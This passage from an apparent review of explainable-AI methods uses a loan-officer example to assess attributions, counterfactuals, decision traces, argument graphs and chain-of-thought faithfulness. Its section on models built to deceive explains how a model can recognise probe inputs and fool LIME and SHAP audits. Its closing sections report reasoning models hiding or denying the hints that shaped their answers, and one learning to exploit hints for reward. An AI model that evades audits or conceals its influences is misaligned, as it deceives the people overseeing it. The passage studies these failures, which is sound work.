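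Krishna and colleagues then measured the problem by applying six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several gradient-based methods, to eight models and four datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants using twenty features. Another used only seven features to describe criminal defendants whom a tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending.

For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan applicants' data, perhaps because it had more features to rank. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same word the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from two gradient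 methods were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

When explanation methods disagreed, practitioners had no good way to decide which one to believe. In a separate survey, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed no idea how to resolve the conflict.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the loan case under rule A, LIME can give each fact 2/3 while SHAP gives it 1/2, because they measure different things, although a screen might label both "importance". An officer would be right to ask what the numbers measure before asking which are more accurate.

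*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make the explanations look more consistent, but agreement isn't evidence that they answer the owner's question. For example, if LIME counts all four versions of the man's file equally, it agrees perfectly with SHAP under both rules, but neither helps the officer.

A single method can also give very different explanations for two nearly identical cases, even when the prediction is the same, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes. An officer who compares this applicant with a similar one from last week might therefore see a difference that comes from the explanation method and not from the aid.

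### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the loan case is general. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

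Suppose someone uses such an attribution to find out whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem implies that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, she can't be sure of doing better than guessing. If her way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when a higher income raises the score, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time when a higher income lowers it. She could get the same guarantees without looking at the model by answering "raises" at random 80% of the time.

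The proof relies on the baseline, which is the group of people SHAP compares the applicant with. Some of them are very different from the applicant, and the attribution depends partly on how the model treats them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, however the model behaves near the applicant, changing its behaviour far away can give the attribution any chosen value. A positive attribution for income therefore doesn't imply that more income would help, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that income makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who drew the second inference in a study of clinical trials, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival.

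Attributions might still work on real models even though a theorem shows that no one can guarantee it. To test this, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed how the output responded to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. This is fairly strong evidence against using SHAP to answer "what if" questions, though SHAP may still have other uses, such as showing that a model relies on a feature it should never have been given.

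*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports failures in much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead of single features. A similar approach for the loan could list the effect on a clean file of the high debt ratio alone, the missed payment alone, and both together. The results are 0, 0 and 1 under rule A, and 1, 1 and 1 under rule B. The officer could tell the rules apart because the outputs are not averaged.

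Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the even more direct method of running the model repeatedly on altered cases, which can often answer a question once people have decided exactly what they want to know. The officer needs only one run, with the missed payment removed.

### Models built to deceive

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's makers are honest. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Slack and colleagues in which dishonest makers could defeat LIME and SHAP. The trick exploits the altered copies these methods use, because changing facts at random produces combinations that rarely occur in real life, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and a model can learn to recognise them.

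Suppose a supplier sells the bank an aid that refuses almost everyone who applies at one branch. The supplier adds a component that detects whether a file looks like a real application, so that the aid applies the branch rule to real files and a harmless rule about debts and missed payments to artificial ones. LIME and SHAP probe the aid mostly with artificial files, so their explanations list debts and missed payments. The officer sees a respectable reason for every refusal, and so does an auditor who relies on the same software.

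The bank can make it much harder for the supplier to disguise the aid's behaviour by testing the aid on files that look real. The man's corrected record is one example, since plenty of applicants have a debt ratio of 52% and no missed payment. To disguise how the aid handles such a file, the supplier would have to make it treat real applicants differently too. An auditor could also compare refusal rates between branches, which requires no explanations.

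Explanation hacking is harder to detect than this kind of fraud because every statement the bank makes is true. The best protection is probably to take the choice away from whoever benefits from it, either by fixing in advance which counterfactuals the screen must show or by letting the officer run her own.

### Why an explanation cannot show that a decision was wrong

A surprising explanation reveals less about a model's mistakes than people often expect. A loan applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances will suspect that something is wrong with the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) finds that even if her intuition about lending is correct, the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

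In one of their examples, a lender wants to accept everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses a woman at 0.2. Her counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved someone just above 0.25, and she objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right, but the model's mistake was to approve the other person, since both are below 0.5 and the lender should refuse them.

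LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it gives a feature the wrong sign and LIME's simple model fits the AI model well enough, the AI model's probability estimate is off for someone with a similar case, though the decisions in all such cases may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar limit for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are almost always enough to keep the output the same.

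They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards:

- **Wrong facts.** The record is false, and the model gives a different output for the true facts.
- **Missing facts.** Something the model never considered would change the decision if the lender took it into account.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models that the lender had equally good reason to choose give a different output for the same person.

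For the last kind, suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse the man and 30 would approve him. If he ought to get the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about him, and if not, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him, even if its overall accuracy is excellent. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should disclose this figure, though they acknowledge that training and checking so many models would be expensive.

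Under rule A, the loan officer has evidence of the first kind, because the aid approves the corrected file. If the bank trusts the aid, it has to accept that the refusal was wrong. She needed both the counterfactual and her knowledge of the payment system to show this. Under rule B, the same knowledge changes nothing. She would need evidence about something the aid doesn't use, such as a signed agreement that the man's employer will pay off one of his debts next month.

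This makes access to the record at least as important as any explanation. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion with the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt ratio on file. A counterfactual might reveal the error, but it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is told only that she has an "insufficient credit history". She has received an explanation, but she can't check it or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

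Huang and Grote are more optimistic than Freiesleben and colleagues about what a counterfactual can justify by itself. They think an applicant has grounds to demand a review if the lender would have approved her had she been of another race, with everything else the same. The two papers are compatible, because Huang and Grote ask only what would justify reviewing a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination and ask what would justify reversing one. The lower standard seems right for a decision owner. Since the officer hasn't decided yet, she needs only a good reason to examine the file more closely, not proof that the aid is wrong.

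*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that no post-hoc explanation can support a real challenge, because anyone who disputes LIME's or SHAP's account is disputing a different system's approximation of the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME, whose weights belong to a simple model fitted to approximate the aid, but it seems too strong for counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "Without the missed payment, the aid recommends approval" describes what the aid itself does with a particular file, and anyone with access to the aid can confirm it.

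### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the owner can't tell which. Lundberg and Lee, who designed SHAP to explain complicated models, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

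Rudin argued that readable models are often as accurate as other models, or nearly so, when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as income or the number of past offences. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She also argued that many models usually fit a set of data about equally well, and that when there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Freiesleben and colleagues use the fact that many models fit about equally well to cast doubt on individual decisions.

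Lundberg and Lee, like Krishna and colleagues, hold that complicated models are often more accurate, particularly on large datasets. Neither paper sets out to test this against the best readable models, so an organisation shouldn't take it for granted. It can train both kinds on its own data and compare them. If the readable model is as good, there is little reason to choose the complicated one.

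If the readable model is slightly less accurate, the comparison should include how the decision's owner uses it. Suppose the aid from the earlier example is a black box that is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants, and a readable model is right about 940. Both are wrong about the same 16 customers whose missed payments the bank caused. If officers using the readable model notice and correct 11 more of these 16 mistakes than they would with the black box, the bank makes more correct decisions with the less accurate model. Experiments would be needed to show whether officers would do this.

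For credit, Rudin's position looks strong. Górski reports that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms because their staff find them easier to work with. The constructed loan aid depends on only two facts, so a bank could show its rule on the officer's screen: "Refuse if the debt ratio is above 40% and there is a missed payment." That rule is clearer than any attribution, but the advantage disappears if the model grows to hundreds of features.

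Her position is harder to defend for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a short rule about either would be useless. It is hard to imagine a readable list of pixel rules that finds cancers as well as the system in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

Other designs fall between the two extremes. Some image models classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, so a doctor can judge the resemblance. *Sum-of-Parts* describes networks that make a prediction by adding up the contributions of groups of features. Those contributions are part of the calculation, so they can't be inaccurate descriptions of it, as LIME's weights can. But a person still has to work out what a group of pixels represents, and the network may have grouped them in a way no doctor would recognise.

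## Decision traces in the form of graphs

When a model has too many rules to fit on the loan officer's screen, the bank can still show her the steps the aid took for this applicant. A trace is a record of the steps, sources and rules that produced an output. Designers often draw it as a graph, with facts, rules or claims as nodes and the arrows between them as edges.

A graph may record the calculation a program used to reach its recommendation, or a language model may have drawn it after it already had the answer. The two kinds can look alike, so the decision owner can judge a graph only if she knows what its edges mean and whether the recommendation would change without them.

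| Graph | What an edge means | Would removing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation that a rule engine or solver executed | The program used this fact or step to derive the next one | Yes, unless another route leads to the same result |
| Path through a knowledge graph | A database records this relation between two things | Only if the aid relied on it, which someone has to test |
| Provenance graph | This item came from that source or processing step | Usually not, but the owner could no longer check the item |
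| Argument graph | This reason supports or attacks that claim | It may, if the aid calculates its recommendation from the graph |
| Graph drawn afterwards from a model's text | This statement would justify that one | No, because the graph is only a drawing; the statement itself may or may not have mattered |

### The loan case as an executed trace

A rule engine is a program that applies written rules to facts. If the bank's aid were a rule engine, its traces for the man's file might look like this:

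```
Rule A
debt ratio 52% --> above 40% limit --+
                                     +-- AND --> refuse
missed payment on record ------------+

Rule B
debt ratio 52% --> above 40% limit --+
                                     +-- OR ---> refuse
missed payment on record ------------+
```

The two graphs differ only in the word where the arrows meet. Removing either arrow prevents the refusal under rule A, but not under rule B, where the other arrow is enough to cause it. If a designer leaves that word out to save space, the graphs become identical, and the officer again can't tell whether correcting the record would help.

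The engine may not produce the second drawing in full, because many programs stop checking an "or" as soon as one condition holds. Under rule B, such an engine would refuse the loan because the debt ratio is above the limit, without checking the missed payment. Its trace would be a single chain from 52% to refusal. Every edge in it would be faithful, but the officer might conclude that the man only has to pay off some debt to get the loan. If the man did so, the engine would then check the missed payment and refuse him for that.

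An exact record of what a program did doesn't always show what it would have done under different conditions. Someone has to work out separately which conditions the outcome depended on.

### How VERDICT reaches a decision

VERDICT, the system from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* that matches patients to clinical trials, does this with its solver, which checks whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together. It works as follows:

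1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula. The formula consists of small conditions, such as "age at least 18", each with a link to the text it came from.
2. A language model searches the patient's record for the value of each condition. If the record has none, a stated policy for missing data may supply a default. Otherwise the condition stays unresolved.
3. The solver checks whether the formula and the patient's values can all be true. If they can, the patient is eligible. The solver's derivation is the trace.
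4. The solver lists the values it had to assume for unresolved conditions.
5. The solver looks for the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions.
6. A language model describes the result in ordinary language for the doctor, without changing the decision.

In the fifth step, if a patient is ineligible, the solver keeps the trial's criteria fixed and searches for the fewest changes to the patient's values that would satisfy them. It may change any of the values. If the patient is eligible, it searches for the fewest changes that would violate the criteria.

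Like other searches for a counterfactual, this one can leave out a condition that matters. Under rule A, the solver could drop either of the man's two facts, but it returns only one solution, so the screen might not mention the missed payment. The paper acknowledges that the choice between equally good solutions depends on how the solver searches. A bank that adopts the method should have the solver list every smallest set.

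The list of assumptions has a similar weakness. If a trial accepts either of two test results and the record already contains one, the solver still assigns a value to the other, and this value appears among the assumptions. A doctor might then order a test to confirm a value that can't affect the decision.

### Self-faithfulness and the pivotal flip rate

The paper calls a decision-maker self-faithful if changing the conditions it names as pivotal changes its decision. The pivotal flip rate measures how often this happens:

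pivotal flip rate = (1/n) Σ [dⱼ ≠ d′ⱼ]

Here n is the number of cases, dⱼ is the decision in case j, and d′ⱼ is the decision after someone changes the conditions that the decision-maker named. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't.

The rate is attractive because nobody has to know the right decision to calculate it. For the same reason, it doesn't measure accuracy, and an aid that applied rule A when the bank's policy was rule B could score 100%. It also doesn't penalise an aid for naming more conditions than necessary. Under rule A, an aid that named both the debt ratio and the missed payment would pass, because changing both leads to approval. But the officer might think both had to change. A bank that uses the rate should also count how many conditions the aid names.

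To test text-only matchers, the researchers took patients whom a matcher had rejected and had a language model rewrite their records so that the stated reasons no longer applied. A second model discarded faulty rewrites, and the matcher then decided again. The matchers changed their decisions in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. Asking one matcher to list what would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. A doctor who used such reasons to tell a patient what to change would often be wrong about whether the change would alter the matcher's decision.

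VERDICT's rate within its own formula is 100% by construction, because the solver picks out conditions as pivotal when changing them reverses the decision. The end-to-end test is a fairer comparison. VERDICT scored 84.3% on that test, which required it to read the rewritten records again from the beginning.

VERDICT probably does better than the best text-only matcher, but the audit was too small to establish by how much. A clinician checked a sample of the rewritten records and found 7 of 15 valid for VERDICT and 15 of 18 for the best text-only matcher. After a correction for this, VERDICT's rate was 80.9% (95% interval 56% to 95%) and the text-only matcher's was 72.7% (65% to 82%). The test also covered only rejected patients, so it doesn't establish whether the conditions VERDICT names for eligible patients would reverse its decision end to end.

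### Accuracy, consistency and a clinician's preferences

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the eligible patients and is right about most of those it calls eligible. On 552 patient-trial pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT scored 0.900 and the best text-only matcher scored 0.884, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result does show that translating the problem into logic did not reduce accuracy, as it might have.

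VERDICT's lead was larger with weaker models. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, it scored 0.754 against 0.691. It also led on a second set of 363 pairs. On that set, another solver-based system did no better than the best text-only matcher with any of the three models, so a solver alone is evidently not enough. The paper attributes VERDICT's advantage to its explicit treatment of missing evidence and assumptions.

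The case for VERDICT is stronger on consistency. Text-only matchers whose prompt included a written policy on how to treat facts missing from a record reached the required decision in 65% to 68% of cases. When the policy had already been applied to each missing fact and the matchers only had to combine the results, they still reached it in only 71% to 81%. A bank using such an aid would treat two applicants with the same missing payslip differently, and neither would learn why. VERDICT applies its policies the same way every time, provided it has identified the conditions correctly.

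A clinician also compared rationales without knowing which system had written them. In 16 comparisons with a matcher called ZSPM, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale 13 times and rated the other three as ties. In another 16, against the best text-only matcher, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale 11 times and the other matcher's three times, with two ties. The clinician was the only rater and is an author of the paper.

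In four of the ZSPM comparisons, ZSPM's decision matched the reference answer and VERDICT's didn't, but the clinician still preferred VERDICT's rationale in three and judged the fourth a tie. The clinician was rating usefulness and may have found the wrong decisions easier to check. But the result is worrying because it is also consistent with a well-organised rationale making a wrong decision more convincing.

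### How a valid trace can lead to a wrong conclusion

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A solver guarantees only that a trace is valid, so the trace can still rest on a false record, such as the man's missed payment.

A trace can also be valid but reach the wrong conclusion because of a translation error. In at least 4 of 40 trials that the researchers audited, VERDICT had encoded only part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". A 70-year-old would then pass the age condition, and every step of the trace would be correct. Such errors were rare overall. The researchers examined all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official answers on the second set, and only 10 came from misreading the text.

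Another 31 came from the treatment of missing evidence. In 14 more, the official answers used a broader standard than strict eligibility. Three involved requirements that no patient record could settle, and in one the trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input.

How a system treats missing evidence can decide a case almost by itself. One patient, a 65-year-old man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness after a hip replacement, was assessed for a trial for people with a blood clot in the lung. VERDICT found him eligible based on his age and sex, with 12 items left to confirm at the first visit. ZSPM rejected him because the record didn't document a scan or blood tests. Both conclusions follow from the record, under different rules for missing information. A doctor who reads "eligible" needs to know that it means "nothing in the record rules him out".

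*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* points out that the policy is also a value judgment. A strict policy excludes more patients with sparse records, and no one is likely to notice, because nobody reviews patients the system never puts forward.

The final step, from logic back to language, can introduce errors too. For a 10-year-old boy with sleep apnoea, VERDICT's rationale listed "stable medical history" with no change of medication as a criterion he met. Three text-only systems correctly reported that his record contained nothing about this. The rationale did include a later request for the doctor to confirm his medication, but a hurried reader could mistake the assumption for a fact. The best text-only matcher made a worse mistake by rejecting the boy for his age, though the trial had no age limit.

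All the patient records in these tests were invented, and those in the larger set were typically only 70 words long. Real hospital records are much longer and often contain contradictions, so misreadings and missing evidence could cause more trouble in practice. The paper also warns that a trace carries "the rhetorical force of formal proof", which might lead a reviewer to check the evidence less carefully. It recommends showing the evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

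A provenance graph can help with false inputs because it traces the inputs to a derivation back to their sources. In the loan case, it might link the missed payment to an entry in the bank's ledger, the entry to a batch of payments, and the batch to the payment system that processed it. These edges don't affect the recommendation, but they let the officer see that the system had failed on the day it processed the payment. An auditor can follow the same edges in the other direction, from the failure to every customer whose record it damaged. But provenance shows only where an input came from, so an input can be false even if its provenance is accurate.

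### Paths through knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, such as "gene A activates gene B". A path is a chain of links from the subject of a question to an answer. Each link is a claim about the world, so it can be true even if the aid never used it.

How much a path explains depends on how it was produced. In *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), small language models moved through a knowledge graph one link at a time. At each step, the software listed the available links, and the model chose one and decided whether to stop. The path is therefore how the model got its answer. But the model with the most accurate answers was sometimes not the one that best followed the path implied by the question, which suggests that models can reach a correct answer by the wrong path.

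In other systems, software retrieves part of a knowledge graph and gives it to a language model, which may or may not rely on it. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) tests whether the model did by removing a node, an edge or part of the path and asking the question again. In one medical example, removing oligohydramnios, a shortage of fluid around a fetus, changed the answer. An owner has good reason to take seriously anything whose removal changes the answer. An edge whose removal changes nothing may still have mattered, because another edge could have been enough to produce the same answer, as under rule B.

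A path can also be a post-hoc explanation. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) computes paths to explain the predictions of a neural network that fills in missing links in a knowledge graph. The resulting paths could look just like ones that a model had followed.

Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PertReason*, provide the clearest evidence that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. They asked models how a drug or genetic change would affect the activity of a particular gene in a cell, and which chain of interactions would cause the effect. They scored the answer and the chain separately, counting a chain as correct if it was unbroken and contained at least half the links in a reference path. Existing models sometimes gave the right answer with faulty logic, or with a chain that implied the opposite effect.

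Kim and colleagues' reference paths are also unproven as mechanisms. For genes whose activity changed, the researchers kept a path only if its activating and inhibiting links together predicted the direction of change found in experiments. Since the change can only be up or down, a wrong path has a fair chance of passing this test. The researchers call the paths proxies and assessed the biological evidence for them separately.

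This research shows that paths can expose a right answer with a wrong reason, and can reveal what an answer depended on if someone tests the edges. It tests models, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would decide better if she could see a path. Paths also suit only some decisions. A debt ratio and a missed payment don't form a chain, though a lender might use a path to discover that an applicant's employer belongs to a company that has just gone bankrupt.

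### Argument graphs that calculate a recommendation

In an argument graph, the nodes are claims and an edge means that one claim supports or attacks another. The graph can therefore include objections, which have no obvious place in a derivation or path. Some designers restrict the edges to a fixed vocabulary. *GroundWork* (2026) does this and also records the source of each component.

Some decision aids use an argument graph to calculate their recommendations, though many argument graphs only describe a debate. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present one such aid, ArgEval, and test it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each treatment. It also gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 and specifies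 when the argument applies. For a particular patient, the software removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a final score for each treatment.

The calculation first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of the attacking arguments into one number:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporting arguments into a number s in the same way. A claim with base score b then gets the score b − b(a − s) if the attack is stronger, and b + (1 − b)(s − a) otherwise.

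Suppose the bank used this method. The claim "lend to this man" has a base score of 0.5, and the bank lends if the final score is above 0.5. The debt ratio and the missed payment each attack the claim with a strength of 0.6. The man's steady job supports it.

| Objections in the graph | Final score if the job counts 0.7 | Final score if the job counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio and missed payment | 0.43 (refuse) | 0.33 (refuse) |
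| Debt ratio only | 0.55 (approve) | 0.45 (refuse) |
| Missed payment only | 0.55 (approve) | 0.45 (refuse) |
| None | 0.85 (approve) | 0.75 (approve) |

The aid follows rule A if a steady job counts for 0.7 and rule B if it counts for 0.5. In ArgEval, a language model supplies these numbers. The graph is faithful in the sense that the recommendation follows from it, but it can't show the officer why the job should count for 0.7.

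The test results also depended on design choices. Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, using labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of the labels, about the same as a language model that only gave each treatment a score, and the worst matched 44%. This measure is lenient, since an aid that always gave a score of 0.5 would apparently match every label. "Recommended" matched scores from 0.5 to 1, "not recommended" scores from 0 to 0.5, and "maybe recommended" scores from 0.25 to 0.75. When Dejl and colleagues compared how the systems ranked the treatments, the best version did slightly better than the plain models.

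Graphs appeal to an owner mainly because she can change them. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets a person edit the arguments behind a single decision and then recalculates the result. In ArgEval, all cases share the same arguments, so a correction made for one patient also applies to later patients in the same situation. The loan officer could add the argument "the bank caused this missed payment", with full strength, as an attack on the missed-payment argument. That would reduce the missed-payment argument's strength from 0.6 to 0 for this man and for every other customer the fault had affected. But a mistaken correction would apply just as widely, so the bank should have someone else review such changes.

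Someone also has to check the graph that the language model writes. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) note in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* that designers usually leave this to another language model. An earlier system of the same type as ArgEval calculated its verdicts without any check on the base scores or on whether each edge should be a support or an attack.

One study tested a language model as a reviewer on 112 argument graphs that people had annotated. The model found nearly all the planted structural defects, such as missing fields and circular support. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of the 112 it gave different verdicts on identical input. It sometimes mistook an exception that blocks an argument for a reason that supports it. In the loan case, that mistake would count the bank's fault as another reason to refuse the man.

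An ordinary program made none of these errors and took about a millisecond per graph. But it can check only the graph's structure, not whether the graph represents the text correctly. Bąba and Chudziak therefore suggest using exact checks first, then language models for what remains, and people for cases neither can settle.

### Argument graphs in law

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that argument graphs are the best form of explanation for AI in law, because legal claims are always open to challenge. They begin with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into six parts. In the loan case, the claim is that the bank should refuse the man. The premises are his debt ratio and his missed payment. The warrant connects the premises to the claim, and here it is the rule that the bank refuses people with both.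 The backing is the lending policy that contains this rule. A qualifier such as "normally" shows how firm the claim is. The rebuttal covers exceptions, such as the bank itself having caused the missed payment.

The rebuttal makes the model useful to a decision owner because it lets the explanation include what the officer knows. An executed trace, by contrast, can include an exception only if somebody wrote it into the rules.

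Formal versions differ in what an edge means. In the original version, by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, every edge is an attack, and an argument is accepted only if all its attackers are rejected. Either the debt ratio or the missed payment would then be enough to defeat the case for approval, as under rule B. The bank could express rule A more directly in an abstract dialectical framework, which gives each argument its own condition for acceptance, such as "unless both objections hold". In a value-based framework, whether an attack succeeds depends on how the court ranks the values behind the two arguments, so removing an edge may change the result in one court but not in another.

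The main example concerns a driver who hit a child crossing the road. The child's side claims the driver was at fault. The driver answers that the child ran out unpredictably. The child's side replies that the driver had time to stop, and he says he reacted as well as he could. The child's side then says he was distracted. It also says he was speeding, and he has no answer to the speeding claim.

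Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the child's side wins because it has the larger set of compatible arguments. This misapplies Dung's method, which doesn't count arguments. In the version they use, a set of arguments must answer every attack on it and have no room for any further argument. Two sets qualify here. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, he reacted as well as he could and the claim against him fails, but his claim that the child was to blame also fails because of the speeding.

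The graph therefore shows the judge that the driver's liability depends on whether he was distracted. This doesn't settle the case, but it is probably more useful to her than a verdict.

Prajescu and Confalonieri also claim that explanations by rules or examples can't be challenged. This is too strong, since the man could challenge a rule-based explanation by showing that the missed payment was the bank's fault. He needs someone with the authority to act on his objection, and a graph can't provide that. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave testing with legal professionals to future work. Lawyers will probably find these graphs familiar because they resemble legal argument, but the paper gives no evidence that judges would make better decisions with them.

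An argument graph can also justify a recommendation without having been used to produce it. For instance, a bank's model might calculate a score, and a second program might then assemble arguments for it. The officer should therefore ask whether the aid calculated its recommendation from the graph.

### Graphs drawn from a model's text

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a language model a question and an answer and has it draw the reasons for and against as a graph. The graph's edges can't have produced the answer, because the model had the answer before it drew them. The paper warns that such graphs may make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is, and its experiment with users had mixed results.

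A graph of the steps that a model wrote before its answer could be more informative. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate what such a graph shows from what the model depended on. For each step, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it, and these become the edges. They then measure how much information the model draws from those earlier steps when it predicts the new one (D₂), and how much more it draws from the rest of its text (D₁). The share that the graph leaves out is

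unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose a language model notes the branch where the man applied, his debt ratio and his missed payment, then recommends refusal. The graph has edges from the two financial facts to the refusal and none from the branch. If the recommendation depends heavily on the sentence about the branch, D₁ is large and the graph is misleading.

Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers to mathematical problems and multi-step questions when this share was high. But the share wasn't consistently related to whether the answers were correct, so the officer couldn't use it to detect mistakes. It also covers only what the model wrote, so if the branch appears in the man's file and influences the model, but the model never mentions it, the measure will miss it.

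## Reasons written by a language model

A written rationale gives a language model's reasons for its answer in ordinary language. The loan officer may well receive her explanations in this form, because a paragraph is easier to read than a table of weights or a graph. But a language model can write a rationale for almost any decision or its opposite. Researchers test rationales by changing a possible influence on the answer and seeing whether the answer changes, which can reveal influences the model never mentioned.

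### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model produces text piece by piece and calculates each piece from all the text before it. If it writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering. But if the officer asks for reasons after she has the recommendation, the model calculates its reply from the file, the recommendation and her question, so the reply can't have produced the recommendation.

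Reasoning written before the answer may not describe what produced the answer either. The model can still draw on the whole file while it writes the answer, so a fact can affect the recommendation directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it. A fact can also shape the reasoning without appearing in it. If the man's branch inclines the model towards refusal, the model may write three paragraphs about his debts and then recommend refusal based on those paragraphs.

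*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that planted reasons in models' reasoning, such as that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The paper reports that the planted reasons affected what the models wrote, but the models didn't disclose this.

Many products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary of it. The officer would then see a recommendation with a short explanation, which may leave out parts of the hidden reasoning.

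### How the cue test works

Turpin and colleagues established the main test of faithfulness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing cues to questions, such as worked examples with a pattern in the position of the right answers, or a claim that an expert favoured one option. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them.

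The test usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

faithfulness rate = switched cases that acknowledge the cue / all switched cases

Suppose the bank adds the note "the branch manager expects a refusal" to 200 files that its aid would otherwise approve. The aid now refuses 40 of them, and the note appears in its reasoning for 10 of those 40 refusals, a rate of 25%.

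The test works best when the cue suggests a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise gets right, because the cue is then the most likely cause of a switch to that answer. *CRoS* (2026) selects questions this way and makes them open-ended, so a model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by guessing.

Researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a person's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. By Young's account, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised the rates a little, then stopped helping. A model that learned in training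 to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which a reasoning model even denied seeing any hints in the question while using one to answer it. So if an officer asks the aid whether anything else influenced its recommendation, they can't rely on a "no".

### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate depended on the hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

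| What the hint claimed | Share of switches that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The kinds of pressure that the models disclosed least often are the ones that seem most likely in an office. A loan file is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key, but it may well contain an earlier recommendation or a senior colleague's opinion.

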